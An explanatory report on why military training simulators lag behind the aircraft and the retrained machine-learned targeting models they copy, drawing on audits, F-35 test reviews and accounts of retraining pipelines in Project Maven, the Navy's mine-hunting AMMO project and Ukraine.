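# Keeping training simulators current with frequently retrained targeting models

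## What it means for a simulator to be current, and what a learned targeting model adds

A training simulator is a machine on which people practise operating an aircraft, weapon or sensor without using the real one. Armed forces rely on simulators because flying hours and live weapons are expensive, and because crews cannot rehearse some situations safely any other way. The practice is useful only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the equipment the trainee will later operate. When manufacturers update that equipment's software or engineers add sensors and weapons, somebody has to make the same changes to the simulator. People in the trade call a simulator concurrent when it matches the equipment.

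Some of this software now includes a targeting model, a machine-learned classifier or detector that finds or labels possible targets in sensor data, such as drone video, for a human operator or a weapon. Developers can retrain the model on new data in days or weeks, and each version makes somewhat different mistakes. An operator may therefore practise with a version that makes different mistakes from the one they later use in operations.

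### Inside a training device

The U.S. Air Force, in *Management of Air Force Operational Training and Undergraduate Aircrew Training Systems* (2023), treats the simulator as one kind of training device. The class includes anything on which people learn and practise the skills for a particular system. Its examples for aircrew range from cockpit familiarisation trainers and part-task trainers to complete weapon system trainers. A simpler device, such as a desktop program on which a trainee marks vehicles in drone video, also belongs to the class.

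The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), which buys and maintains the service's equipment, diagrams the parts of a simulator in its briefing *PEO Training* (2025). The simulation of the trainee's own aircraft is at the centre and includes the operational flight program, the software that runs an aircraft's mission computers, sensors and weapons. It is surrounded by models of the sensors, munitions and aerodynamics, along with signature data (how objects look to a radar or an infrared camera) and code for physical interactions. The trainee handles panels, a stick and a throttle, and an image generator draws the world outside. A separate slide covers the scenarios and "constructive entities" (computer-controlled aircraft and air defences) that the trainee meets in that world. The stored exercises, threats, scenes and scripted events make up the device's scenario library.

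Engineers can bring the operational flight program into a simulator by installing the aircraft's own electronics, moving the original code onto a commercial computer (called rehosting), or writing an imitation. Caylor, an engineer at the simulator maker CAE, writes in *Concurrency* that using unmodified aircraft equipment "virtually guarantees" matching performance in most cases. An imitation is less certain to match because it includes only the quirks of the original that its programmers knew about.

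The simulated surroundings also need upkeep, because they can be several years out of date even when the simulator copies the aircraft perfectly. *Hyper-Concurrency* (Fields, Mobeck and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft that receives a new type of radio. The simulator then needs the updated flight program and a model of the radio. Often it also needs a model of how the data link behaves and how its signals travel, which the training environment may never have had. The paper adds that simulated threats need frequent updates to match the latest intelligence.

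### Two meanings of concurrency

The U.S. Air Force defines concurrency as a match between the configuration and operation of the training system and those of the real system, "to the extent necessary to provide required training". For training devices, the match covers the operational flight program, mission software, weapons, hardware and third-party systems. Caylor goes slightly further, saying that the simulator should be current with the aircraft or a little ahead of it, so that crews train on a new system before they use it in flight.

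Simulators need to be current because they train habits. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on the Operation and Modification of Flight Simulator Training Devices* (1991) states that flight simulators "instill habits and decrease reaction time". A pilot who has reached for the same switch two hundred times no longer thinks about it. Training is meant to produce this automatic response, but it can become a problem if the switch has moved in the aircraft.

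Concurrency differs from fidelity, the degree to which a simulated environment correctly represents the real one to the operator. A simulator can reproduce last year's aircraft very accurately and still be out of date. The qualifying phrase in the Air Force definition leaves someone to judge which differences matter for training. This is often manageable for a cockpit, where a new radar mode matters but a different part number on a cooling fan does not.

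Version labels help show whether a simulator is current. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon test office's fiscal year 2025 review of the fighter, lists aircraft software 30R08 and the corresponding simulated aircraft, 30S08. It also describes an Air Force plan to open a simulation site in Nevada with cockpits in an earlier configuration, 30S02, and bring in 30S08 later. Anyone who knows the numbering can tell from the labels that the 30S02 cockpits do not match the newest aircraft software.

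In weapons buying, "concurrency" has another meaning, the overlap between developing a weapon and purchasing it. The Congressional Budget Office used it that way in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), and this is still the common meaning in reporting on the F-35's cost and years of delay. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says* (2017), the Defense Department put the cost of this overlap in the original F-35 programme at nearly $2 billion. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) still lists high levels of concurrency as a major driver of the programme's cost growth and delay. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, instead uses the word as praise in *Ready for Any Mission*, which says a new software build keeps training devices "concurrent" with what pilots find in the jet.

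A programme's managers can therefore want less of one kind of concurrency and more of the other. Clearer names are acquisition concurrency for the overlap in buying and simulator concurrency for the match between device and aircraft. The two are connected when a manufacturer develops an aircraft and its simulator in parallel because, as Fields and colleagues observe, the simulator's builders are then copying a design that is still changing.

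### What a targeting model puts on the screen

Automatic target recognition, the older military name for this work, has three steps, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The system detects something of interest in the sensor data, classifies it, for example as a vehicle or a person, and then tracks it. One Ukrainian module that CSIS examined, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. CSIS reports that in Ukrainian practice people still decide whether to attack.

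The operator typically sees a box around an object with a word beside it. For each frame of video, a typical detector computes many candidate boxes and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for every class the detector covers. The software discards near-duplicates, then displays each remaining box whose highest score is at or above a fixed number, the display threshold. Some displays also show the score, usually labeled "confidence".

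Training raises a model's confidence scores on boxes that match the labelled examples and lowers them on the rest. This does not guarantee that the scores match real frequencies, so a label with a confidence of 0.80 may not have an 80 per cent chance of being right. Lowering the display threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. An empty patch of screen may mean that there is no vehicle there, or that a vehicle scored 0.59 on a display set to 0.60.

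All of this depends on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by repeatedly running labelled images through it and adjusting the weights slightly to bring its outputs closer to the labels. They retrain it by repeating this process with new data, starting either from scratch or from the existing weights. This produces a new version, whose weights normally stay fixed until the next release.

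Most of the reasons for retraining targeting models come from the war in Ukraine. A model that isn't retrained becomes less accurate as the battlefield grows less like its training data. A team called Avengers, now part of the Ministry of Defence, first trained its models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, according to CSIS. The models lost much of their value when Russian forces left the north of the country and their vehicles stopped moving freely along those roads. The team turned to drone footage, which differed in angle, resolution and object size. Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and they camouflage the real ones. Avengers checks its models on pictures of tanks in various colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. New equipment also requires retraining. When an unfamiliar drone appears, the engineers of Zvook, a network of listening posts,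 have to collect recordings of it before their software can recognise the sound.

### A change without a description

Conventional software changes too, and simulator builders have decades of experience keeping up with it. An engineer who changes a flight program starts with a description of what the change should do, such as add a radar mode, use a different symbol for friendly aircraft, or require an extra step before weapon release. Some version of that description usually reaches the people who run the training, who can then update the simulator and rewrite the lesson.

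Retraining produces no equivalent document. The developers know what data they added, perhaps four thousand new pictures of vehicles under nets, and they can measure average accuracy on a set of test images. They do not automatically get a list of the scenes the new version will get wrong, because retraining can change weights throughout the model, and the weights that raise the score of a netted tank also affect the scores of haystacks and tractors. The pattern of errors can therefore change while the screen, buttons and manual stay the same, and the change goes unrecorded unless someone looks for it.

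Targeting models differ from ordinary software only in degree, since updates to ordinary software also break functions that no one meant to change. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the F-35's 30R08 software during fiscal 2025, and many of them, according to DOT&E, concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. But a tester who finds that a radar mode has stopped working can compare it with a requirement, call it a defect and send it back. No requirement lists which of ten thousand photographs of tractors a targeting model must get right, so a model that has traded some old errors for new ones may be working as its developers intended.

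This makes the official definition of simulator concurrency somewhat harder to apply. A targeting model falls fairly naturally under "mission software", so on a strict reading a training device with an old version is out of date. On a looser reading the device is current, because an inspector who compared its menus, symbols and procedures with those of the real system would find no difference.

### One operator, two versions

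Suppose Sergeant Holm learns in January to watch video from a reconnaissance drone, using a training device that runs version 1 of a targeting model. In April she joins a unit that uses version 7. Version 1 is her practised version, the one she last trained with, and version 7 is the fielded version, the one in operational use. Her version lag, the number of releases her practised version is behind the fielded one, is six. The display threshold is 0.60 at both the school and the unit. The table gives invented scores for the class "armoured vehicle or gun" on five objects she might see in one morning.

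| Object in view | Score, version 1 | Score, version 7 | Change on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 0.94 | 0.93 | None |
| Tank under an anti-drone net | 0.48 | 0.83 | A correct box appears |
| Tractor at the edge of a field | 0.71 | 0.35 | A false box disappears |
| Burnt-out armoured vehicle | 0.52 | 0.77 | A false box appears |
| Towed gun beside a hedge | 0.66 | 0.54 | A correct box disappears |

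If a wreck should get no box, each version handles three of the five objects correctly. Someone who compared only the totals would miss that four of the five results have changed.

In January, Holm worked out how version 1 went wrong and formed sensible habits around its errors. She learned to distrust boxes at the edges of fields, since so many turned out to be tractors, and to search under nets by eye. Wrecks never got a box, so she stopped thinking about them. Guns beside hedges did get one, so she stopped looking along hedges. In April she still discounts boxes at the edges of fields, though they now usually mark real tanks. She spends minutes searching nets that the model already handles. When a box appears on a burnt-out hull, she takes it for a live vehicle, and she misses the gun beside a hedge because it has no box.

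Three things have gone out of date here. The first is the device, if the school still runs version 1. The second is the scenario library, whose authors built the scenes the previous autumn, before anti-drone nets were common, and included hardly any wrecks. The third is Holm's expectations about when to trust the box.

The model, the scenes and an operator's training can go out of date separately. Suppose the school's technicians load version 7 in April but keep the old scenes. The next class then watches tanks in the open and tractors in fields, on which version 7 makes few mistakes, and graduates trusting the model too much. With new scenes and the old model, the same class would learn to search every net by hand, a habit already obsolete at the front. If the technicians update both, the next graduates will start work with a version lag of zero, but Holm, who is hundreds of kilometres away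 and has not used the simulator since January, will still have a lag of six.

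## How simulators fall behind the aircraft and weapons they copy

Little public information exists about how long armed forces take to deliver a new targeting model to a training device. Aircraft are much better documented, and their simulators have received new software late for at least forty years. Most of the causes of these delays would also apply to a targeting model.

### The update chain

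When engineers add a mode to a fighter's radar, the change usually has to pass through seven steps before pilots can practise with it in a simulator: modification of the aircraft, release of the data, funding, a contract, integration, verification and accreditation, and installation at each base.

Delay can begin before engineers finish the radar mode. Simulator builders who start from a draft of the operational flight program have to redo part of their work whenever the aircraft's engineers revise the draft, and builders who wait for the final version start months behind. Fields and colleagues describe a traditional approach in which engineers update the aircraft first, then the test equipment, and the training devices last.

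The builders also need data from the aircraft's manufacturer, such as the code, a description of how it connects to other equipment, and measurements of the radar's performance. A manufacturer short of engineers tends to put them on the aircraft first. *Contract Management* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that Boeing, which supplied F-15C simulators to the Air Force, had trouble getting information from other programmes. The Air Force did not know this, because under its contract it could not see the work before service began. It certified the simulators only after pilots had started using them.

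The simulator update then needs funding, and the programme office that pays for training devices is often separate from the one that pays for the aircraft, with its own budget. A training office that hears about the radar mode after submitting its budget request may have to wait a year to request the money. Once it has the money, it negotiates a new contract or a change to an existing one, and the office and the contractor may disagree about whether the original price already covered the work.

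Integration means making the new flight program work with the rest of the simulator, including the radar model, the simulated threats and the image generator. Aircraft developers build their own simulations, but Fields and colleagues note that these often do not run in real time or cover only part of the surroundings, so the simulator's builders have to rework them. An old simulator may need new computers too.

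Engineers next verify the simulator by checking that it matches its specification, and validate it by comparing its behaviour with the real aircraft's. To accredit it, a responsible official formally decides that it is good enough for a stated purpose. Testers who want to predict how a fighter would fare against enemy missiles need stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate than an instructor teaching radar modes does, so a simulator can be in use for training long before anyone accredits it for tests.

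The last step is installing the update at every base. Col. Charles Ryan, who ran the Air Force's simulators division, said in NTSA's *Air Force Aims for Common Virtual Training Environment* (2022) that the service and its foreign partners had some 2,400 virtual devices worldwide. These ranged from desktop trainers to full-motion simulators with 360-degree domes. Each update can require a technician's visit and a security check, and students cannot use the device during the work.

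Most of these steps follow one another, so their delays add up. Suppose the whole chain takes 18 months and the aircraft gets new software every 12. By the time pilots can practise on one version, the aircraft has had the next one for six months. Even if everyone keeps to schedule, the simulator will never catch up. If a targeting model were retrained every month, the simulator would be 18 versions behind.

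### What auditors found from 1991 to 2020

In November 1989 the Department of Defense Inspector General began an audit of 63 flight simulators that had cost about $1.1 billion. The services then operated about 800 complex simulators. The auditors concluded that the services were not modifying simulators at the same time as the aircraft. The Air Force's two weapon system trainers for the F-15E, a strike fighter, had flight software that differed significantly from the aircraft's, which affected the air-to-air and air-to-ground radars, targeting and navigation. Updated software for the Navy's six F-14A trainers was due up to two years late, so the trainers fell short in electronic warfare, threat modelling and the simulation of a reconnaissance pod. The weapon system trainers for the SH-2, a naval helicopter, had such poor visual cues that crews used them only to rehearse procedures.

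The auditors mostly blamed late or missing funding. The Navy had funded $4.6 million of the $14.9 million it needed to upgrade the SH-2 trainer. The Air Force had $143 million of unfunded work on the F-15E trainer, including engineering changes, software support and visual systems. The services had also been slow to identify which changes the simulators needed.

The services' records were often too incomplete to show how late the simulators were, and the F-14A's two years is the only duration in the audit. The auditors also could not determine how the outdated configurations had affected aircrew training, and the services had not always carried out the evaluations that might have shown this. To make up for the shortfalls, units often gave pilots more flying hours and instructor time.

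The Inspector General made no recommendations, on the grounds that the services had already recognised the problem and were working on it. As far back as fiscal 1984, a review by Air Force generals had recommended funding simulators early, protecting that funding, and giving simulator changes the same priority as aircraft changes.

GAO found that by 1997 the Air Force was describing its simulators for the F-15C, F-15E, F-16 and AWACS (a radar surveillance plane) as "obsolete or grossly non-concurrent". Air Force instructions called for funding simulator changes together with aircraft changes, but the service repeatedly spent the money on other things when procurement funds were short.

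It then tried buying training by the hour instead of buying simulators. Contractors would build and own the devices, keep them matched to the aircraft, and earn back their investment through hourly fees. The fees came from the operations and maintenance budget, so the simulators no longer competed with new weapons for procurement funds. The Army adopted the same model for its helicopter school in 2003.

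The Air Force estimated that the programme needed $790 million for fiscal 2002 to 2007, but approved $266 million. The F-15C centre at Langley in Virginia opened on schedule, but the one at Kadena in Okinawa opened 14 quarters late and the one at Lakenheath in England 17. Air Force officials told GAO that most of the original dates had only been "notional", but the contractors had based their prices on them.

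This did the most damage to the F-16 program. Lockheed Martin had bid about $70 million less than the government's estimate because it spread its development costs over all the planned sites, including those the Air Force had no obligation to open. When sites were delayed, the company reported that the work was no longer financially viable. In April 2003 it stopped all work on concurrency, saying the contract did not cover it.

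The Air Force did not give its simulator contractors a separate grade for concurrency, meaning how closely a simulator matches the current aircraft. It graded the contractors periodically, and good grades earned them extra years of work. Half the score came from the satisfaction of pilots and crews, and the rest from such things as the availability of the simulators and the quality of the company's proposals. The Army gave concurrency 20 per cent of its score. Lockheed Martin's F-16 work received a "very good" up to July 2003 and a "satisfactory" from then until January 2005, and the company earned a one-year extension.

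Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for checking the software. Officials told GAO that pilots filled them in hurriedly and had a reason to rate their training generously, since those who called it inadequate might have to repeat it. Even so, pilots would probably notice a missing radar mode and complain, but they would be less likely to notice an outdated targeting model, because its boxes and labels look the same as the current one's.

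The Air Force had not made sure that anyone would keep its new F-16 simulators current. It decided to let the contract expire in June 2007, but it owned none of the hardware, software or data and so had nothing to pass to a successor. GAO warned of a training gap that could last more than two years. Officials did describe the new simulators as big improvements on the old ones, and the director of operations at one F-16 centre called the hardware and software outstanding.

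The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety reported similar complaints in its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020). Congress had created the commission to study crashes and other mishaps, and the commissioners visited more than 200 organisations. They found that units often lacked simulators with the same configuration and flight characteristics as their aircraft. Several units said their contracts did not provide the engineering support needed to keep simulators running and up to date. The commission called the result "negative training", meaning that pilots practise skills in ways that conflict with what they would do in flight. It offered no measurements of the effect, so the report leaves open whether outdated simulators actually make pilots worse.

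Crews of older aircraft had the worst support because the services were spending their money on newer ones. In 2017 the Air Force removed the KC-135 tanker simulator from McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas, expecting the new KC-46 to take over soon. But the KC-46 was delayed, the KC-135 kept flying most refuelling missions, and its crews at McConnell had to travel to other bases for simulator time.

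Units keep using simulators partly because they are cheap. According to the commission, an hour in an F-16 cost $14,000 to $16,000 in fiscal 2019, while an hour in its simulator cost $900. The commission recommended that the services link simulator upkeep to aircraft production and upgrades, and eliminate the lag in software. Air Force generals had asked for much the same in 1984.

### The F-35's two kinds of simulator

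The F-35 is the best-documented recent case, but most of the public dates concern a simulator that was built for testing.

For ordinary training, most F-35 pilots use Full Mission Simulators, which Lockheed Martin supplies to bases around the world along with smaller devices. The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is a separate government facility at Patuxent River, Maryland, where testers run trials that they cannot run on an outdoor range because the trials need too many threats at once or must be kept secret. The two are easy to confuse, and Luckenbaugh (2025), in *F-35 Program Office Fielding New Simulators for Mission Training*, counts the JSE among "full mission simulators". However, a delay in one is not evidence of a delay in the other.

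The JSE opened later than its original date of 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, announced that pilots completed the last of the 64 missions for the F-35's initial operational test there on 21 September 2023. In January 2024 the facility added four F-22 cockpits to its eight for the F-35, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy, Air Force Fighters to Train as a Joint Force* (2024). Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that it now hosts hundreds of pilots a year.

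Two organisations have to keep the F-35 simulator up to date. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the fighter for the American services and their foreign partners, supplies the simulated aircraft, known as the F-35 In-a-Box. A joint Air Force and Navy organisation manages the simulated environment around the aircraft, including the threats.

### The 30R08 delay

Aircraft software 30R08 first flew in a development aircraft in December 2021. The programme planned three iterations and a release to squadrons in March 2023. In February 2024 the operational testers, a joint American, British and Australian team, stopped testing because of critical deficiencies and poor stability. They allowed limited testing to resume in October 2024 and began dedicated operational testing, the full mission trials that precede release, only in September 2025. By then the developers had needed at least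 13 iterations, and the Pentagon test office DOT&E had no release date to report. The two previous versions also took more iterations than planned, with seven instead of four for 30R06 and eight instead of three for 30R07.

In August 2024, engineers at Patuxent River started integrating 30S08, the matching simulated aircraft. The test team's stop order was still in force, so the engineers were working from software that the team had found too unstable to keep testing.

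30R08 broke functions that had worked in earlier versions, and six of the 17 deficiency reports from fiscal 2025 were in the most severe category. Simulator builders must either copy a broken function, which makes the simulator wrong as soon as the aircraft's programmers repair it, or leave it working and have pilots practise with a function that does not currently work in their aircraft.

The table compares the original aircraft plan and the simulator dates in DOT&E's fiscal 2024 review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, with the position a year later. American fiscal years begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

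| Milestone | Earlier plan | Position at the end of fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30R08 released to squadrons | March 2023 | No date |
| 30S08 usable at Patuxent River | Late fiscal 2025 | October to December 2025 |
| 30S08 accredited for operational tests | Fiscal 2026 | Early fiscal 2027 |

The first usable version of 30S08 was to receive only limited testing, with validation continuing through fiscal 2026. DOT&E also gives a later date of July to September 2027 for accreditation at both Patuxent River and a second site, Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

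Accreditation in late 2026 would come about three and a half years after the planned release of the aircraft software, 30R08, but squadrons did not have that software either at the end of September 2025. The simulator's lag is better measured against the software squadrons were flying, 30R07, which they had received in May 2022. The Nellis site was due to open by the end of 2025 with up to 12 F-35 cockpits in the 30S02 configuration, which the testers had used in 2023. Going by the numbering, those cockpits would be five versions behind the aircraft when the site opened.

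Progress at Nellis since then is hard to date exactly. HII, a contractor on the project, predicted initial capability in 2025 and full integration by 2028 in *Nellis Warfighters to Begin Training on Next-Gen F-35 Simulator in 2025* (2024). ASDNews' *HII Partners with USAF and RAAF* (2025) suggests that the company had run an exercise there with Australian crews by June 2025. In April 2026, Naval Aviation News still listed Nellis as under development, along with sites at Fallon in Nevada and Edwards in California.

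Later versions of the aircraft may have no matching simulator model. The next F-35 In-a-Box after 30S08 is 40S03, for aircraft with newer computers. The Joint Program Office had contracted for only one more delivery after that. DOT&E called this unacceptable and wants the office to fund a simulator model for every release of new capabilities in Block 4, the F-35's current upgrade programme. The office plans to order more once the Block 4 plan has matured, which is understandable given how often the plan has changed. Any further models will need new funding and new contracts, a process that could not keep up with a targeting model that has a new version every month.

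### Who owns the data

In July 2023, a year before the Air Force's F-35 simulator site at Edwards was due to open, the service had a building and was receiving the hardware but could not get the software it wanted. Lockheed Martin and the Joint Program Office had not agreed on terms for the data needed to simulate Block 4, according to Defense One's *Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator*. Lt. Col. James Petersen, who commanded a test squadron at Edwards, said the matter was partly outside his unit's control because it depended on contracts between the programme office and the company.

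Lockheed Martin owns the technical data rights to the F-35, so the Pentagon has to pay the company to install new software, weapons or hardware in the jets or the simulators. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called it a "serious mistake" to let a contractor keep those rights and promised not to repeat it with the next fighter. Buying the rights at the start costs more but lets the government bring in other companies later. The Air Force did not have that option when its contractor stopped updating the F-16 simulators.

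The dispute's effect on the opening of the Edwards site is unclear. The site was due to open in the summer of 2024 and was still under development in April 2026. But Petersen had not expected Block 4 jets to be flying there in 2024, so a simulator without the disputed data might have matched the local aircraft quite well for a while.

The same problem could arise with a targeting model. Its supplier may be reluctant to give the weights to the company that runs the training device, because anyone with the weights can copy the model.

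### How late the Full Mission Simulators are

There appears to be no public figure for how far the Full Mission Simulators lag behind the aircraft. DOT&E's published dates are for the JSE. Lockheed Martin, which makes both the aircraft and the simulators, says in its account of pilot training that it works "in lockstep" with the programme office to keep the software in the two matched, but it gives no dates that would let an outsider check this.

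The one clue available suggests that simulators might sometimes receive new software before the jets do. In February 2025 Lockheed Martin planned to put software 30P08 into pilots' training devices that year. The F-35 programme uses an R for versions in development and testing and a P for final production versions, so 30P08 is the production form of 30R08. Squadrons were still waiting for it at the end of September 2025. If Lockheed Martin kept to its plan, at least some simulators may have received it first.

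Updating a simulator shortly before its aircraft is useful. If the update comes much earlier, pilots get used to functions that their aircraft lack, and the simulator may contain an iteration that the developers later revise. A programme that measured only how late its simulators were would miss this kind of mismatch.

F-35 pilots make roughly half of their initial qualifying flights in the Full Mission Simulator, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Lightning II Training*. Small air forces rely on simulation even more. Luckenbaugh reports that Capt. James Rorer, who directs training systems in the Joint Program Office, told a conference in December 2025 that some customers will only ever own 20 or 40 of the jets and have to make them last. Rorer believes those customers can get relevant practice for specific missions only in simulators. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the typical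 simulator is a month behind the jet, a year behind or slightly ahead.

### Several configurations in service at once

Even a simulator updated on time won't match every pilot's aircraft if those aircraft differ. Most F-35s have a set of computers and displays called Technology Refresh 2, or TR-2. Newer ones have TR-3, which upgrades the mission computers, memory and cockpit displays. By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 aircraft with TR-3, while the American services had received 812 F-35s of all kinds.

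The newer TR-3 jets lacked some combat functions that the older TR-2 jets had, because the programme had switched those functions off to get the TR-3 computers working reliably. The services began accepting these jets in July 2024 and at first used them only for basic training flights. According to DOT&E, the services had not received any combat-capable TR-3 aircraft by the end of fiscal 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* also describes the newer jets as unable to fly in combat.

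A base with both kinds of aircraft therefore has no single correct version to install. If technicians load the TR-3 software, pilots of older jets practise without functions they have in the air, and if they load the TR-2 software, pilots of newer jets practise with functions their aircraft lack. The base can run both, but somebody then has to maintain two versions and make sure each pilot gets the right one.

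The number of combinations grows with the number of device types. Besides the Full Mission Simulator and the JSE, Lockheed Martin is beginning to field the Modified Mission Rehearsal Trainer, a smaller, cheaper device. The Navy is developing another small trainer, FENIX, which emulates the aircraft's flight program. If all four had to support both hardware configurations, engineers would have to keep eight combinations current, not counting the software versions within each.

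The aircraft also change configuration. In June 2026, a Navy depot delivered its first F-35Bs converted from TR-2 to TR-3 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). When a converted jet returns to its squadron, a simulator that used to match it no longer does.

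## How often targeting models are retrained, and how far behind operators fall

F-35 squadrons can wait more than three years for new aircraft software, while staff on another American military project once retrained a targeting model six times in five days. How far behind an operator falls depends on how often the model is retrained, how long engineers take to prepare each new version for the simulator, how often technicians update the simulator, and how often the operator returns to practise on it.

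### From field data to a new version

A retraining pipeline is the series of steps that turns field recordings into a new version of a model. *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (Chen, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes one at General Atomics, a military drone maker, for a targeting model that recognises objects at sea. The model receives data from an aircraft's sensors, and red and green boxes appear on an operator's screen. The model might, for example, keep labelling one kind of fishing boat as a patrol boat.

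To correct this, the developers need pictures of the boat. Raw video from flights goes into a "data lake", a store for unsorted files. Most of it is useless for training, since a four-hour flight may contain only ten seconds worth keeping. Reviewers and software pick out the useful clips and move them to a searchable collection. Software also tags each clip with details such as whether it shows day or night and how much of the target is hidden. A developer can then search for night-time clips of small boats and may find only three.

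Next, people label the pictures by drawing a box around each boat and naming its type. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer known as Walrus, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, says that labelling data, cleaning it and training the model are the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work.

The developers then train several candidate models at once, each with a different mix of data and settings, such as how strongly each batch of images changes the weights. Computing power limits how many experiments they can run at this stage. Software logs what went into each experiment, a job that developers have often done in spreadsheets.

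They test each candidate on labelled images that weren't used to train it, because a model can do well on images it has already learned from.

The best candidate goes into a model registry, a catalogue of finished versions with their settings and test results. A different team then installs the model from the registry in the larger software that the operator uses. Before General Atomics had a registry, developers saved results in their own folders, and the company did not consistently track a model's weights after release. At that time, a simulator builder might not have been able to find out reliably which version was on the aircraft.

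Once the new version is in use, monitoring software compares its performance with the developers' test results and reports any gap. Recorded mistakes, such as any clips in which the new version now labels patrol boats as fishing boats, go back to the data lake for use in building the next version.

People may examine the data closely during retraining or hardly at all. *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, which Brower-Sinning wrote in 2021 for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a manual process in which a data scientist begins by comparing old data with new, working out what the model got wrong, and choosing which examples to add. These checks take up much of the scientist's time. An automatic pipeline may skip them and simply fit the old model to the new data, which Brower-Sinning warns is faster but risks a wider range of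 errors later. Skipping the checks also leaves instructors with less information about how the model's behaviour might change.

### What the General Atomics figures measure

Chen and colleagues report that automation cut the pipeline's running time by 75 per cent, a saving of only a few minutes.

The researchers estimated how long an experienced user spends on typing, clicking and other small steps. They used a method from the study of computer interfaces that assigns each action a standard time, such as 1.1 seconds to move a mouse and 0.2 seconds to click. By this estimate, the user spends 222.3 seconds on one run by hand and 54.0 seconds with the automated pipeline. Writing up the model's configuration for the team that installs it takes 75 seconds, about a third of the manual total.

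The estimate leaves out labelling, computer time for training, and the time people spend choosing experiments and judging the results. The researchers assumed that these would take about as long with automation as without it. If they take nine days, automation shortens the release by less than three minutes. The saving grows when developers run many experiments. Five would take about 11 minutes of hands-on work in the manual process, but would require only a few more typed lines in the automated pipeline.

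The model's accuracy rose by about 10.6 per cent between October 2022 and May 2023, while its training data grew by about 11 per cent. Chen and colleagues credit the automated pipeline with letting the team keep up with data from the field, which is plausible. But they did not compare it with a team retraining by hand on the same data, so the new pictures might have produced much of the gain without the pipeline. They also don't say how many versions were released in those seven months, and they give no release dates to support their claim that manual retraining often takes months or years and automated retraining takes weeks or days.

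### Project Maven

The Pentagon created Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, its deputy chief, told a conference on 1 May 2018 that staff had retrained the project's first deployed model, at Africa Command, six times in five days.

Floyd said a model trained on data from one region may make "a few silly mistakes" when it first reaches another, according to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site. The team had therefore put a "train AI" button on the analyst's screen. If the model labelled a palm tree as a person, for example, the analyst could press the button to save the video frames before and after the mistake. Labellers, some of them airmen waiting for their security clearances, corrected the frames. Developers then retrained the model, and the new version was back in the field in about a day or less.

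The pace of six retrainings in five days was probably temporary, since the team was adapting the model to an unfamiliar region. Floyd gave no figure for the months that followed.

Maven also shows that a force may field more than one version of a model at once. Floyd expected separate models for different regions, with operators choosing the one that suited their mission. Operators could also want different confidence thresholds. One might ask to see only detections at 80 per cent or higher, while another might go down to 20 per cent to catch things that a person would normally miss. Two analysts with the same version could therefore see different boxes. A training device set at 80 per cent would be poor preparation for someone who works at 20 per cent, even if its model were up to date.

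Later retraining changed what Maven's models could recognise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took operational control of the project in January 2023, had not usually trained its models on destroyed equipment. It began to do so because of the war in Ukraine, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*. After such a change, an operator like Sergeant Holm, who had practised on a version that put no boxes on wrecks, would need to know that a box on a burnt-out vehicle could mean the model had recognised it as destroyed.

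### The Navy's mine hunters

The U.S. Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) retrains the models that underwater drones use to detect mines. A Navy briefing by Capt. Cameron Chen (2025) gives the MK 18, a small underwater vehicle, as the leading use. In *Arize Ai — AMMO*, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, says the pipeline must be able to monitor models after deployment, get data out, retrain quickly and prepare the new model for the particular hardware.

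The Navy used the new system at an exercise in autumn 2023. The system cut the time needed to update a model by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. A 97 per cent cut would leave between five and six days. Verdict, a business news site, reports the same reduction, citing a Defense Innovation Unit statement. Neither the Navy nor the unit appears to have published a newer figure.

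Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, reports more recent claims from a supplier, Domino Data Lab. The company says updates that used to take up to six months now take days. Thomas Robinson, its chief operating officer, said underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment.

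The Navy had just awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. A year earlier the company had received $16.5 million, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and the project was already expanding beyond mines. The larger contract suggests the Navy finds the system useful, but it provides no new measurement of speed.

AMMO's figure is the time needed to produce an update, which can be much shorter than the time between updates. A team that can retrain a model in six days may do so only twice a year if the mines and the seabed stay the same. An operator's version lag depends on the time between updates, which the Navy does not appear to have published.

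### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has a stronger reason than most countries to retrain quickly, but it has published few retraining intervals. The most specific one is for the Zvook listening posts. CSIS reports that engineers take about a week to collect enough recordings of an unfamiliar drone, then remotely upgrade the software at every post.

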